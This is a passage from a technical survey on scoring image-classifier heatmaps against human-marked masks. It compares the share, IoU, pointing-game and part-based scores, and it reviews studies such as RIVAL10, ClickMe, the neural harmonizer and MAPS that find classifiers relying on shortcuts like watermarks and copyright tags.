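More careful outlining cannot show whether a classifier relies on the right property of a marked region. The features that Kondapaneni and colleagues marked include the grey belly of the Bohemian waxwing and the yellow belly of the cedar waxwing. The mask covers the belly in both cases. A classifier that relied on the belly's colour could have the same heatmap as one that relied on its texture, and both would match the mask.

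In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) computed heatmaps for two face classifiers, one for "pointy nose" and one for "big nose". They used gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method. In their example, the heatmaps for both classifiers highlighted the nose but did not reveal that the classifiers were using different features.

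Altering the face did reveal it. Cohen and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a set of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. They shifted these numbers in the direction that lowered the "pointy nose" score, rebuilt the face and ran both classifiers on the result. They then calculated

relative change = (change in the "big nose" score) / (change in the "pointy nose" score)

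A value of 1 means the two scores move together, and −1 means one rises as much as the other falls. For alterations that lowered "pointy nose", the average relative change in "big nose" was −0.86, so lowering "pointy nose" by 0.5 would typically raise "big nose" by about 0.43. For alterations that lowered "big nose" instead, the average relative change in "pointy nose" was −0.42.

The similarity of the heatmaps is not very surprising, because the two classifiers share every layer except the last. A plain gradient heatmap also keeps only the absolute value of each gradient, so a score S and its opposite, −S, always have identical heatmaps. Cohen and colleagues give only one example of the overlap, but the difficulty is general, because a heatmap marks locations without showing which property of a location mattered.

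Other required features are relations between parts of an image. In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (Dadras, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three experts with a background in art or design marked the regions that explain why a photograph has a composition label such as "centre" or "diagonal". On a scale from 0 (no pixels in common) to 1 (identical regions), agreement between pairs of experts averaged 0.95 for "rule of thirds", but only 0.60 for "diagonal" and 0.53 for "pattern".

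For the label "horizontal", one expert might mark the sky and another the ground below the same horizon. In about half of the photographs with this label, at least one mask agreed better with the others after Dadras and colleagues swapped its marked and unmarked areas. Scoring a heatmap against one expert's mask could therefore penalise it for highlighting an area that another expert would mark. The experts also rated whether their mask or an automatically drawn line explained the label better, and only 12% of the ratings for "diagonal" favoured the mask.

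### Semantic match

Cinà, Fernandez-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, propose a way to test whether a highlighted region stands for the concept that a person sees in it. Their worry is that people accept a heatmap because it fits their expectations. A doctor who sees a heatmap over a build-up of fat in the liver may assume that the model has learned to recognise fatty liver. The procedure turns such an impression into a hypothesis that can fail:

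1. Choose an image and its heatmap, and state what the heatmap seems to highlight, such as a dog's tail.
2. Compute heatmaps for many other images, and collect the images whose heatmaps are within a set distance of the first one.
3. Collect the images that fit the hypothesis, in this case those that show a tail.
4. Measure how far the two collections overlap.

Suppose 200 images have a similar heatmap, 250 show a tail, and 150 do both. Then 75% of the images with a similar heatmap show a tail, and 60% of the images with a tail have a similar heatmap. Both percentages matter because, if the classifier responded to hindquarters in general, most images with a tail would have a similar heatmap, but so would many images without one. Since the distance limit is arbitrary, Cinà and colleagues also vary it and report the AUC, which is 1 if the distances perfectly separate images with a tail from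 those without, and 0.5 if they do no better than chance.

The nose classifiers would probably fail this test, as they should. If the "pointy nose" heatmap highlights the nose in every face, many faces with similar heatmaps will not have a pointy nose.

Cinà and colleagues tried the procedure on a network that had to decide whether a red rectangle was big or small compared with the other shapes in the image. A shape counted as big if its area exceeded Max − k × (Max − Min), where Max and Min are the areas of the largest and smallest shapes and k averages 0.29. If those areas were 1,000 and 200 pixels and k was 0.29, the cut-off would be 768 pixels. The network was right 91.5% of the time. However, the red rectangle, the largest shape and the smallest shape together tended to receive less than half of the total importance in the SHAP heatmaps, although nothing else should have affected the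 answer. Cinà and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the network relied on a spurious correlation.

The experiment is a weak test of the procedure. A typical hypothesis was that at least 10% of the heatmap's total fell on the red shape, and the distance between two heatmaps was the difference in that percentage. Images that fit the hypothesis therefore tend to have similar heatmaps by this measure, so the high AUC values are to be expected. None of the hypotheses concerned relative size, the concept the network was supposed to learn. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure, like any comparison with a mask, assumes reasonably faithful heatmaps.

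### The same mask in different forms

Even when everyone accepts the same mask, the result of the comparison depends on how researchers represent the mask and measure its agreement with the heatmap. In *Unpacking the Evaluators*, Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) used two collections of artificial shapes, one flat and one three-dimensional, along with brain MRI slices and chest CT scans. From each mask they derived a region, a boundary, a bounding box and a point. They compared these with heatmaps from four attribution methods, using several measures of agreement. Each measure had two versions, one using the heatmap's full values and the other only the top 10% of pixels.

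Switching between the versions changed which form of the mask matched best for one of the four methods on the flat shapes, one on the brain images, two on the three-dimensional shapes, and three on the chest scans. For Grad-CAM on the chest scans, the bounding box was the best-matching form when the full values counted and the worst when only the top 10% did.

The ranking of the attribution methods also changed. The table shows each method's average agreement with the tumour region in the brain images, in standard deviations above or below the average for all combinations of method and mask. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a finer one.

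| Attribution method | Full heatmap values | Top 10% of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.14 | 1.21 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1.23 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| Plain gradients | −0.54 | −0.64 |

Both columns use the same classifier, images and tumour masks. A researcher who used the full values would conclude that Guided Grad-CAM agrees best with the masks, while one who used the top 10% would conclude that Grad-CAM does.

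Karagoz and colleagues recommend matching the measure to the kind of heatmap, for example by using overlap measures for methods that highlight compact regions. But this lets a researcher choose a measure that makes a method look good. When testing whether a classifier meets a requirement, it seems better to let the requirement determine the form of the mask, and to settle both before looking at any heatmaps.

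### Features that nobody listed

People can only require features they know about, and a classifier may find good evidence that is not on their list. Kondapaneni and colleagues grouped the regions that mattered to their bird classifier and found groups that matched none of their masks. One group, for the white-throated sparrow, seemed to correspond to two white wing bars that the identification guide describes but the researchers had not marked.

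Cohen and colleagues used an autoencoder to alter a photograph of a mallard so that a classifier's "waterbird" score fell. The classifier had been specially trained to rely less on backgrounds. In the altered image, the bird's nostrils were smaller. Few people would think to list nostrils as a required feature, but Cohen and colleagues suggest that large ones may be real evidence for a waterbird, since one group of seabirds has an enlarged salt gland at the base of the beak. This is speculative, because the mallard does not belong to that group and the autoencoder had trouble altering birds.

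One can reply that a requirement is a standard for acceptance and does not have to describe all the valid evidence. A driving examiner can require learners to check the mirror and still accept that good drivers also listen for traffic. On this view, a classifier fails if it does not use a required feature, but its use of evidence outside the mask is only a reason to investigate. A classifier that used the nostrils could pass if it also used the required features. If it used only the nostrils, it would fail even if its labels were always right, which may be acceptable until somebody has checked that nostrils are a sound basis for the decision.

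But some features found outside the mask don't belong on the list. For the cedar waxwing, Kondapaneni and colleagues linked one unmatched group to the guide's remark that the birds often perch at the tips of thin branches. Thin branches may be evidence for a waxwing, as grass is for a cow, but they are part of the bird's surroundings rather than the bird itself.

The reply is also unconvincing if the list comes from the classifier being tested. Ghobrial and colleagues suggest using heatmaps to draw up requirements for classes such as handwritten digits, whose distinguishing features are hard to put into words. A person looks through a trained network's heatmaps and picks out the features that recur. This is a reasonable way to find candidates, but checking the same network against the resulting list would be circular. If the person mistakenly listed a shortcut as a required feature, the network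 would pass by using it.

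## How is a heatmap scored against the required features?

A score is a single number that measures how well a heatmap matches an annotation mask. The common scores measure different aspects of the match, so the heatmap that does best on one may do worst on another. In the formulas below, h_p is the heatmap's value at pixel p, G is the set of pixels in the mask, and S is the set of pixels that the heatmap highlights at a chosen threshold. Bars, as in |G|, mean the number of pixels in a set.

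### The share of the heatmap inside the mask

The simplest score adds up the heatmap's values inside the mask and divides by the total:

share = Σ_{p in G} h_p / Σ_{all p} h_p

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Nguyen, Oberföll and Färber (2020) call this score ObAlEx, short for "object aligned explanation". They rescale each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, then average the share over the images the classifier labels correctly. They don't need a threshold, so faint values count too.

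The share is high whenever the heatmap is concentrated somewhere inside the mask, even if most of the mask is blank. In the toy classifier's lake photograph, people require the head and the wing. The occlusion map has both of its 2 points on the wing, so its share is 100%. The Shapley map has 3.5 of its 5 points on the head and wing, so its share is 70%. Both maps explain the same classifier, but the occlusion map scores higher even though it leaves out the water, which the classifier uses, and the head, which people require.

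Rescaling can change the share substantially. The random-masking map of the same photograph gave 4.25 to the wing, 4 each to the head and the water, and 3.25 to the tag, which has no influence. The wing and head together therefore have a share of 8.25 / 15.5, or 53%. Subtracting this 3.25 from every part raises their share to 1.75 / 2.5, or 70%. Negative values are a bigger problem because they can bring the total close to zero, so the analyst has to drop them or convert them to positive values before calculating the share.

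Nguyen, Oberföll and Färber used the share to follow a network as it learned to tell dogs from cats. They retrained only the last few layers in one version and the last two blocks of convolutional layers in another. Accuracy stayed the same in both versions, but the share ended up clearly higher in the second with every attribution method they tried. One of these methods, occlusion, uses only the network's output, so the difference probably wasn't just a side effect of how Grad-CAM uses the retrained layers. The masks came from another neural network, and the researchers judged 91% of the 200 they checked by hand to be accurate.

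### Allowing for the size of the mask

A share of 70% is impressive if the mask covers 20% of the image, but a uniform heatmap would do equally well if the mask covered 70%. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) correct for size with a measure called relative relevance, which is the mean heatmap value on an object divided by the mean over the whole image. If the share is s and the mask covers a fraction m of the image, relative relevance is s/m, which is 3.5 in the first case and 1 in the second. They applied it to a network playing the game Breakout, where the ball covers so few pixels that its share would be small however heavily the network relied on it.

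The ratio that Bach and colleagues used to compare a neural network with an older classifier runs the other way:

μ = (mean of h_p outside the object) / (mean of h_p inside the object) = [(1 − s) / (1 − m)] / [s / m]

The ratio μ is 1 for a uniform heatmap and lower when the evidence is denser on the object. If 70% of the evidence falls inside a mask that covers 20% of the image, μ is about 0.11. Bach and colleagues used bounding boxes as masks and warned that the background inside the boxes makes the ratio inexact.

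Bach and colleagues wanted to measure how much each classifier relied on context, meaning the object's surroundings. The older of the two, a Fisher vector classifier, describes many small patches of an image by how they differ from typical patches, averages the descriptions over the whole image, and feeds the result to a linear classifier. This procedure does not separate the object from its surroundings. Before measuring context, they checked the Fisher vector heatmaps by replacing regions of the image with noise. The classifier's score fell faster when they replaced the highest-scoring regions first than when they chose regions at random.

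| Class | Fisher vectors, average precision | Neural network, average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% |
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 60.0% | 71.8% |

For sheep, the heatmaps showed the network's evidence along the animal's outline. The Fisher vector classifier relied on the texture of the wool and on the grass, and it counted a human face as evidence against "sheep".

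Lapuschkin and colleagues later tested the copyright tag that the Fisher vector classifier relied on for horses. The tag appears in about a fifth of the horse photographs. Cutting it out weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision considerably and left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting it into a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's label from "car" to "horse".

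The ratio μ alone could not have established this. It would be high whether a classifier relied on the tag or on the wooden hurdles horses jump over. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the Fisher vector heatmaps for "horse" by similarity, they found four patterns: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, and the tag in upright and in wide photographs. Averaging μ over the whole class would mix all four. The same grouping method showed that the neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue strips that padded the photographs to a square. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

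### The pointing game

The pointing game uses only the heatmap's highest-valued pixel. The heatmap scores 1, a hit, if that pixel lies in the mask and 0 otherwise, and the average over many images is the hit rate. The pointing game suits a heatmap that marks one decisive detail of a large object, but a single stray pixel can turn a hit into a miss. Both of the toy classifier's heatmaps score a hit, because the wing has the highest value in each. The score doesn't show that the occlusion map leaves out the head, or that the Shapley map gives as much value to the water as to the head.

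Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, average such scores over a set of images and report the result next to accuracy. In one experiment, they trained three copies of a network to detect smiles in photographs of faces. All three had an accuracy of 92% to 93%. The table shows how often the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell in each marked region.

| Marked region | Network A | Network B | Network C |
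|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth | 84% | 0.2% | 39% |
| Nose | 2% | 54% | 30% |
| Eyes | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Hair | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Skin | 99% | 100% | 100% |

If the mouth is the required feature, network A does well and network B fails almost completely. Grad-CAM maps are coarse and the mouth and nose are next to each other, so the exact split between these two features may be unreliable, but the difference between A and B is large. The row for skin is much less informative because, as Bang and colleagues point out, the skin region is large and contains the smaller features, so a hit on the mouth also counts as a hit on the skin.

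The minimum baseline for a hit rate is the mask's share of the image, because a randomly placed point would hit the mask that often. In another experiment, the researchers added a coloured square to images of handwritten digits and trained one network on images where the colour indicated the digit. It classified 99.6% of similar images correctly, but 46.1% when the colours were random. The highest point of its gradient map fell on the digit in only 4.8% of images. When the researchers used the square as the mask instead, the hit rate was 93.7%, although the square covers about 3% of the image. A second network, trained with random colours, provided a clear baseline, with a hit rate of zero on the square.

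### Overlap between two regions

Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, turn the heatmap into a region S and compare it with the mask using three scores:

IoU = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

ground truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|

saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|

IoU stands for intersection over union. It is 1 only if the two regions are identical. Ground truth coverage is the fraction of the mask that the heatmap highlights, and a heatmap that highlights the entire image gets full marks. Saliency coverage is the fraction of the highlighted region that lies in the mask, and a single highlighted pixel on the object is enough for full marks. The two coverage scores together determine IoU:

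1 / IoU = 1 / (ground truth coverage) + 1 / (saliency coverage) − 1

The two coverage scores can't be worked out from IoU alone. A heatmap that highlights half the mask and nothing else has an IoU of 0.5, and so does one that highlights the whole mask and an equally large area outside it. The first heatmap misses required features and the second includes extra ones, so it makes sense to report both coverage scores.

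The next table shows all these scores for the toy classifier, assuming the four parts of the image are the same size and the threshold is 15% of the heatmap's maximum.

| Score | Occlusion map | Shapley map |
|---|---|---|
| Share inside the mask | 100% | 70% |
| Outside-to-inside ratio μ | 0 | 0.43 |
| Pointing game | hit | hit |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Ground truth coverage | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Saliency coverage | 1.00 | 0.67 |

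The occlusion map scores better on share, but the Shapley map scores better on IoU. At a threshold of 80%, only the wing remains in both maps, so the two maps have the same region scores.

Boggust and colleagues sort decisions into eight categories based on the scores and whether the label is correct. The examples come from photographs of vehicles and dogs.

| Match between heatmap and mask | Label is right | Label is wrong |
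|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Human aligned: nearly the whole trailer truck | Confuser: a moped, labelled "motor scooter" |
| High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | Sufficient subset: only a tractor's tyre | Insufficient subset: the faces of two dogs in a shopping cart, labelled "whippet" |
| Low IoU | Sufficient context: a helmet, for "snowmobile" | Distractor: a church behind a moped, labelled "church" |
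| High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | Context dependent: a streetcar and its tracks | Context confusion: a truck and the field beside it, labelled "harvester" |

The scores don't establish everything the category names imply. A heatmap can be labelled "sufficient subset" without anyone hiding the rest of the image to check that the subset is sufficient. The toy classifier's occlusion map gets this label because it highlights only the wing, yet the classifier does not output "bird" when only the wing is visible. The Shapley map of the same decision would count as "context dependent", or as "human aligned" under a lenient cut-off.

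The categories also overlap. IoU is never higher than either coverage score. For example, a heatmap that highlights a tenth of the mask and nothing outside it has an IoU of 0.1. It fits "sufficient subset" by its coverage scores and "sufficient context" by its low IoU, even though it highlights no context.

The categories are still a practical way to find images worth a closer look. Boggust and colleagues went through them with a dermatologist for a network that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign. The "sufficient context" category included images where the network relied on artefacts that appeared only in the collection's benign images. After seeing how many such images there were, the dermatologist said they would discard the model. But the dermatologist was interested in images where the heatmap covered a lesion and some of the skin around it. Cancerous cells can extend beyond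 the visible edge, so low saliency coverage in these images might mean that the mask was too small.

### Chance, and the choice of threshold

Region scores need a chance baseline as well. If the heatmap highlights a fraction a of the image without any relation to a mask that covers a fraction m, the IoU to expect is roughly

am / (a + m − am)

Two regions placed at random have an intersection over union (IoU) of about 0.05 if each covers 10% of the image, and about 0.43 if each covers 60%. An IoU of 0.4 is therefore a strong result for a beak but a poor one for a bird that fills the frame. Region size also limits the maximum score. If a heatmap highlights 5% of the image and the mask covers 50%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even if every highlighted pixel is on the object.

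The formula assumes that a chance heatmap is equally likely to highlight any part of the image. This baseline is too easy for real heatmaps to beat, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. When Lapuschkin and colleagues averaged a network's heatmaps for ships, the most relevant region was the centre of the image. A fixed bright spot in the centre would be a harder baseline, as would the heatmap of a different photograph from the same class.

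There is no standard threshold. Bang and colleagues kept gradient values more than one standard deviation above the mean, but used a threshold of 0.5 for Grad-CAM maps, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their average IoU for ImageNet classifiers ranged from 0 to 0.2 with gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, and they advise against comparing classifiers across attribution methods. In their photograph examples, Boggust and colleagues kept the five most supportive segments of each image. Trying several thresholds and reporting all the results would at least show whether a conclusion depends on the threshold.

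### A score for each part

A single mask for the whole object cannot show that a heatmap covered the wing and ignored the head. Tursun, Kalkan and colleagues (2024), in *Part-based Quantitative Analysis for Heatmaps*, therefore score every part separately. If G_p is the mask of part p, and G is the mask of the whole object, they compute

R_p = |S ∩ G_p| / |G_p|

P = |S ∩ G| / |S|

score of part p = 2 × P × R_p / (P + R_p)

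R_p is the fraction of part p that the heatmap highlights. P is the saliency coverage for the whole object. It is the same for every part because a highlighted background pixel can't be assigned to a particular part. Highlighted pixels outside the object therefore lower the score of every part that the heatmap highlights.

At Tursun and colleagues' threshold of 0.5, the toy classifier's occlusion map scores 1 for the wing and 0 for the head. The Shapley map scores 0.8 for each because it highlights both completely but also highlights the water. The score of 0 at least reveals that the occlusion map misses the head, which the share of 100% concealed.

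One study compared four networks on 4,598 photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects with marked parts. The typical part score, an average of medians, ranged from 0.39 for an older convolutional network to 0.63 for a vision transformer. When the study kept one network and changed only the attribution method, the typical score ranged from 0.37 for guided backpropagation to 0.63 for a relative of Grad-CAM. The attribution method mattered about as much as the network, so a low score for a part is weak evidence against a classifier until other attribution methods also give it a low score.

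Scores for separate parts can still suggest what to investigate. Tursun and colleagues divided each lung in a set of chest X-rays into three sections and found that a network's heatmaps highlighted the left lung more for COVID-19 and the right lung more for viral pneumonia. Scoring the heatmaps against a single mask of both lungs would have hidden this difference. After they retrained the network on images with random rectangles erased, the COVID-19 heatmaps covered both lungs more evenly and accuracy rose from 95.0% to 96.0%. The emphasis on one side may have been a shortcut, but random erasing can also improve a network for other reasons.

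In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) extend the idea to any part of an image that can be named, including parts of the background. A segmentation program looks for a list of named segments in each image, such as eyes, mane and watermark. They average the heatmap's values over each segment's pixels, take the absolute value of that average, and rank the segments by the result. Averaging keeps large segments from ranking high because of size alone, but it favors small segments with a few bright pixels.

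One test of the method used networks trained to tell horses from zebras, with watermarks placed on some of the zebra photographs. When 10% of the zebra photographs had a watermark, the watermark ranked near the bottom of the 12 segments, with an average rank of 9.7. At 15% its average rank was 5.0, and at 25% it was 2.3, ahead of the eyes. The problem was harder to see from the network's accuracy, which at 25% differed by only 3.6 percentage points between test images with and without watermarks. When all the zebra photographs had watermarks, the difference was 50 points.

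This suggests the segment score could be a useful early warning, but only for shortcuts that someone lists or that the segmentation program finds on its own. Any other shortcut gets no rank. Hinns and Martens had listed "watermark" because they had added the watermarks themselves.

### Overlap scores and people's decisions

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether a heatmap with a good overlap score helps people work with a classifier. Each of the 320 lay users saw photographs with the classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some users also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. One group judged everyday objects and animals, and another judged dog breeds.

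The researchers then took 150 correctly labelled photographs from each collection and scored the heatmaps against the objects' bounding boxes using IoU, the pointing game, and a localisation test. A heatmap passes the localisation test if a box around its highlighted region has an IoU above 0.5 with the object's box. For Grad-CAM on the everyday photographs, the correlations between these scores and users' accuracy were 0.22, 0.21 and 0.15. The correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on the dog photographs and for a second attribution method on both collections.

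The heatmaps did not help users much. Across all the everyday images, including some that the researchers had altered to fool the classifier, users who saw only the label and the confidence were right 72.4% of the time. Users with Grad-CAM were right 72.6% of the time, and users with similar training images 76.1%. Another group saw maps from a program that outlines the most conspicuous object in a photograph, independently of the classifier. They were right 72.1% of the time, which did not differ significantly from the Grad-CAM group. Such maps should also get high overlap scores, since the program is designed to find the object. They would therefore make a good baseline for testing any claim that a high score reflects the classifier's reasons.

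The weak correlations count less against overlap scores than they seem to, because Nguyen and colleagues calculated them only for correct labels. Accuracy in those cases is how often users accepted the label, and someone who can see a lorikeet in the photograph hardly needs a heatmap to do that. The study shows that overlap poorly predicts whether a heatmap helps people judge labels, but users were not asked to find shortcuts. The most useful heatmap for finding a shortcut may well have a low overlap score, as the one that exposed the copyright tag would have.

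## What has the comparison found in trained classifiers?

Researchers have compared hundreds of trained networks with human markings, and the results conflict. Some of this reflects real differences between networks, but much of it comes from how each study measured what a network relied on. In one collection of photographs, for example, two measures of how much a network relied on the object ranked the same networks differently.

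### Object and background in RIVAL10

*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) introduced RIVAL10, a collection of 26,484 photographs from ImageNet, a large set of labelled images. The photographs fall into ten classes, such as bird, ship and truck. Paid online workers recorded which of 18 attributes each object had, including beaks, wheels and floppy ears, and outlined the object and its attributes. On control images, their outlines had an average IoU of 0.745 with reference outlines, so a heatmap with an IoU of 0.7 would match the reference about as well as a trained worker does.

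The networks included standard ResNets (a common convolutional design), vision transformers, and ResNets trained on images altered slightly to mislead them (adversarial training). Others had learned without class labels, by matching images to captions (CLIP) or matching altered copies of the same image (SimCLR). The researchers gave each network a new final layer for the ten classes, and each then labelled more than 90% of the test images correctly.

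One measure of reliance was the IoU between the object's outline and the Grad-CAM map, cut at half its maximum. The other used no heatmap. The researchers added random noise to the object alone or to the background alone, and recorded the accuracy in each case, a_fg and a_bg. If ā is the average of the two, relative foreground sensitivity is

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

The denominator is the largest possible gap between the two accuracies, given their average. A network with 50% accuracy under object noise and 70% under background noise has an RFS of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. A network with 85% and 95% has a smaller gap but a higher RFS, 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, because the largest possible gap at an average of 90% is 20 points.

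Grad-CAM overlap was similar across network types, but RFS differed widely. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS, far below standard ResNets, and SimCLR had the next lowest. Yet the heatmaps of the adversarially trained ResNets matched the objects fairly well. Replacing the background with plain grey also reduced accuracy most for these ResNets and SimCLR, which supports the result of the noise test. Noise and grey areas both make images unlike the training data, so neither test measures reliance alone. The RFS ranking also depended on the amount of noise, because the transformers' RFS rose with more noise while that of the ResNets stayed about the same.

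The two measures were more consistent with each other across classes than across networks. Ships and birds had low foreground sensitivity in most networks. When Moayeri and colleagues sorted the photographs by how poorly the heatmap matched the object, the worst matches showed water and coasts for ships, and twigs and bird feeders for birds. The heatmaps thus helped identify background features a network might be using, although their average overlap with the object did not show which networks relied on the background most.

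Covering a single attribute with grey usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The largest average drop, for CLIP ResNets, was about 3.5%. Moayeri and colleagues take this to suggest that attributes people find informative matter little to the classifiers. That seems too strong, because most people would also recognise a truck by its cab and trailer if its wheels were covered.

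### Agreement with the parts people choose

ClickMe, an online game, collects more detailed human judgements than an object's outline can record. A player paints over the parts of a photograph that seem most useful for recognising the object, while a neural network classifies the object from the painted parts alone. Averaging over players gives a map of how often people chose each pixel. Players most often chose animals' faces and the working parts of tools.

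Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared these maps with plain gradient heatmaps from 84 networks. For each photograph, they computed the rank correlation between the two maps, which is 1 if the pixels rank in the same order in both and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They then divided the average by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two random halves of the players.

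DenseNet121 agreed most with people, reaching 38% of the human level, or a raw correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement tended to fall as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network in the study at 85.8%, reached only 22% of the human level, the same as a network with 63% accuracy.

All these scores are low. As a control, Fel and colleagues used the average of all ClickMe maps, a blob near the centre that is the same for every photograph. Only 42 of the 84 networks produced heatmaps that matched people's choices better than this average did.

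Shrinking the gradient maps by a factor of 4 or 16 did not remove the trade-off between accuracy and agreement, which suggests that it comes from the networks rather than from fine speckle in the maps. The trade-off also appeared with maps from Clicktionary, a version of the game in which a second person does the guessing.

A third test did not use the networks' heatmaps. Fel and colleagues showed 199 people and the networks images in which only some of the pixels chosen by Clicktionary players were visible, and asked whether there was an animal. They compared how fast the people's and networks' accuracy rose as more of these pixels appeared. The more accurate networks again resembled people less. This makes it harder to attribute the whole trade-off to gradients, but the tests do not measure quite the same thing. Across the ordinary networks, agreement with people on this test correlated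 at 0.51 with agreement on ClickMe, and at only 0.21 (not statistically significant) with agreement on Clicktionary.

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) repeated the ClickMe comparison with newer networks and smoothed gradients. This time, agreement with the human maps was highest for an adversarially trained ResNet50, whose heatmaps captured about half the variance in those maps, and it dropped steeply among more accurate networks. The researchers think the more accurate networks rely on features such as background textures, and they show a transformer's heatmaps highlighting watermarks and backgrounds.

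Adversarially trained networks score very well on ClickMe and very badly on RIVAL10's noise test. Both results could be accurate, because a network can respond most strongly to the parts people choose and still fail when the background is noisy. But gradient heatmaps may also overstate how closely these networks match people, because adversarial training directly alters the response to tiny changes in pixels. It could make the heatmap look more human without a matching change in which parts of the image the network relies on.

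Existing networks also differ in design, size and training data, which confounds comparisons between them. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by training one design in 11 ways. The training objectives ranged from only assigning labels to only modelling what images look like. Agreement with ClickMe was highest for a mixture of the two. The training objective can therefore change agreement with people even if the design and data stay the same.

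### The neural harmonizer

Fel and colleagues also tried to remove the trade-off by training networks to match the human maps. Their method, the neural harmonizer, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = λ × Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖ + classification loss + penalty on large weights

Here g is the network's gradient heatmap and φ is the ClickMe map. Pᵢ blurs and shrinks a map to scale i, so the match need not be exact to the pixel. The function z rescales each map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the plus sign keeps only the values above the mean. The weight λ sets how much the match counts.

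Harmonized versions of four networks agreed better with people and were more accurate. A vision transformer's agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the human level, and its accuracy improved by 4%.

The rise to 72.6% applies only to gradient heatmaps. When Fel and colleagues used attention rollout instead, the gain disappeared: the correlation with the ClickMe maps was 0.393 for the ordinary transformer and 0.38 for the harmonized one. They suggest that the training changed how the network combines information for a decision, not where it directs attention. The training may instead have mainly changed the gradients, since the penalty acts on them. The test with partly hidden animals favours a real change in behaviour, because the harmonized transformer responded more like people even though the loss did not include that test.

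### Showing people what the heatmap highlights

Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, compared heatmaps with human vision without asking anyone to mark an image. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for a photograph.
2. Keep the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 5%, and make the rest grey.
3. Show the result for a tenth of a second and ask which of two objects it was.
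4. Measure people's accuracy on each masked photograph, and correlate it with their accuracy on the intact photographs.

A high correlation means that the same photographs are easy or hard in both forms, which suggests that the visible pixels include the evidence people normally use.

The researchers first tried the procedure with 12 attribution methods on pairs drawn from 11 networks, where they could also compare the heatmaps directly. For most networks, the methods that gave a pair more similar heatmaps also made the pair respond more similarly to the masked photographs. For ResNet-50, the two rankings of the methods had a correlation of 0.70, though this figure is optimistic because it comes from the mask size that gave the best result. The best attribution method, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had an average behavioural correlation of 0.73. Deconvolution, an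 older relative of guided backpropagation, was the worst, but only slightly lower at 0.66.

Muzellec and colleagues then tested people on 40 photographs, using noise-averaged gradients from a ConvNeXt network. With only 5% of the pixels visible, people chose the right object 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At every mask size, the correlation with their performance on the intact photographs was at least 0.40. When people saw the whole object on a grey background, their accuracy was 93%, but the correlation was only 0.38. Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the object alone does not explain how people recognise it. The low correlation may partly be a ceiling effect, since accuracy varies little when people get nearly every photograph right. Still, the result is a reason not to treat an object's outline as a map of the evidence people use.

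The networks' responses to the masked photographs also predicted how well people did on the intact ones. Muzellec and colleagues report that noise-averaged gradients did significantly better here than deconvolution, with a p-value of 0.009. However, their test statistic (t = 1.888 with 5 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.06, so the evidence from people is weaker than reported. A similar comparison with two monkeys gave a clearer difference.

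In MAPS, the more accurate of the 11 networks agreed better with people about which photographs were hard, with a correlation of 0.90. ConvNeXt matched people best, although a ConvNeXt had one of the poorer ClickMe scores. The apparent conflict with the ClickMe trade-off may not be real, because the correlation is based on right and wrong answers rather than heatmaps, and two observers can fail on the same photographs while using different parts of them. The masking experiment is more relevant, but keeping the top pixels tests only whether they are sufficient for recognition. People may recognise a dog from the pixels that mattered to ConvNeXt and still normally rely on others.

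### Attention maps and human gaze

In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) studied networks that write captions for images instead of choosing a class. Each network has an encoder that processes the image and a decoder that writes the words. The researchers paired each of two encoders, a convolutional network (CNN) and a vision transformer (ViT), with each of two decoders, a transformer and an LSTM (an older design that carries a running memory from word to word), and trained all four combinations on the same captions.

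One study compared the decoder's attention weights with the eye movements of 49 people on 200 photographs. Some people described the whole scene, and others described what a person in it was paying attention to (the "social" task). People don't necessarily look at the features they would require as a reason, but the scoring problem is the same as with masks.

The table gives the rank correlation between attention and gaze as a percentage of the correlation between two people. The last two columns remove the part that a general tendency to look at the centre can explain. Molmo is a much larger vision-language model that the researchers did not train.

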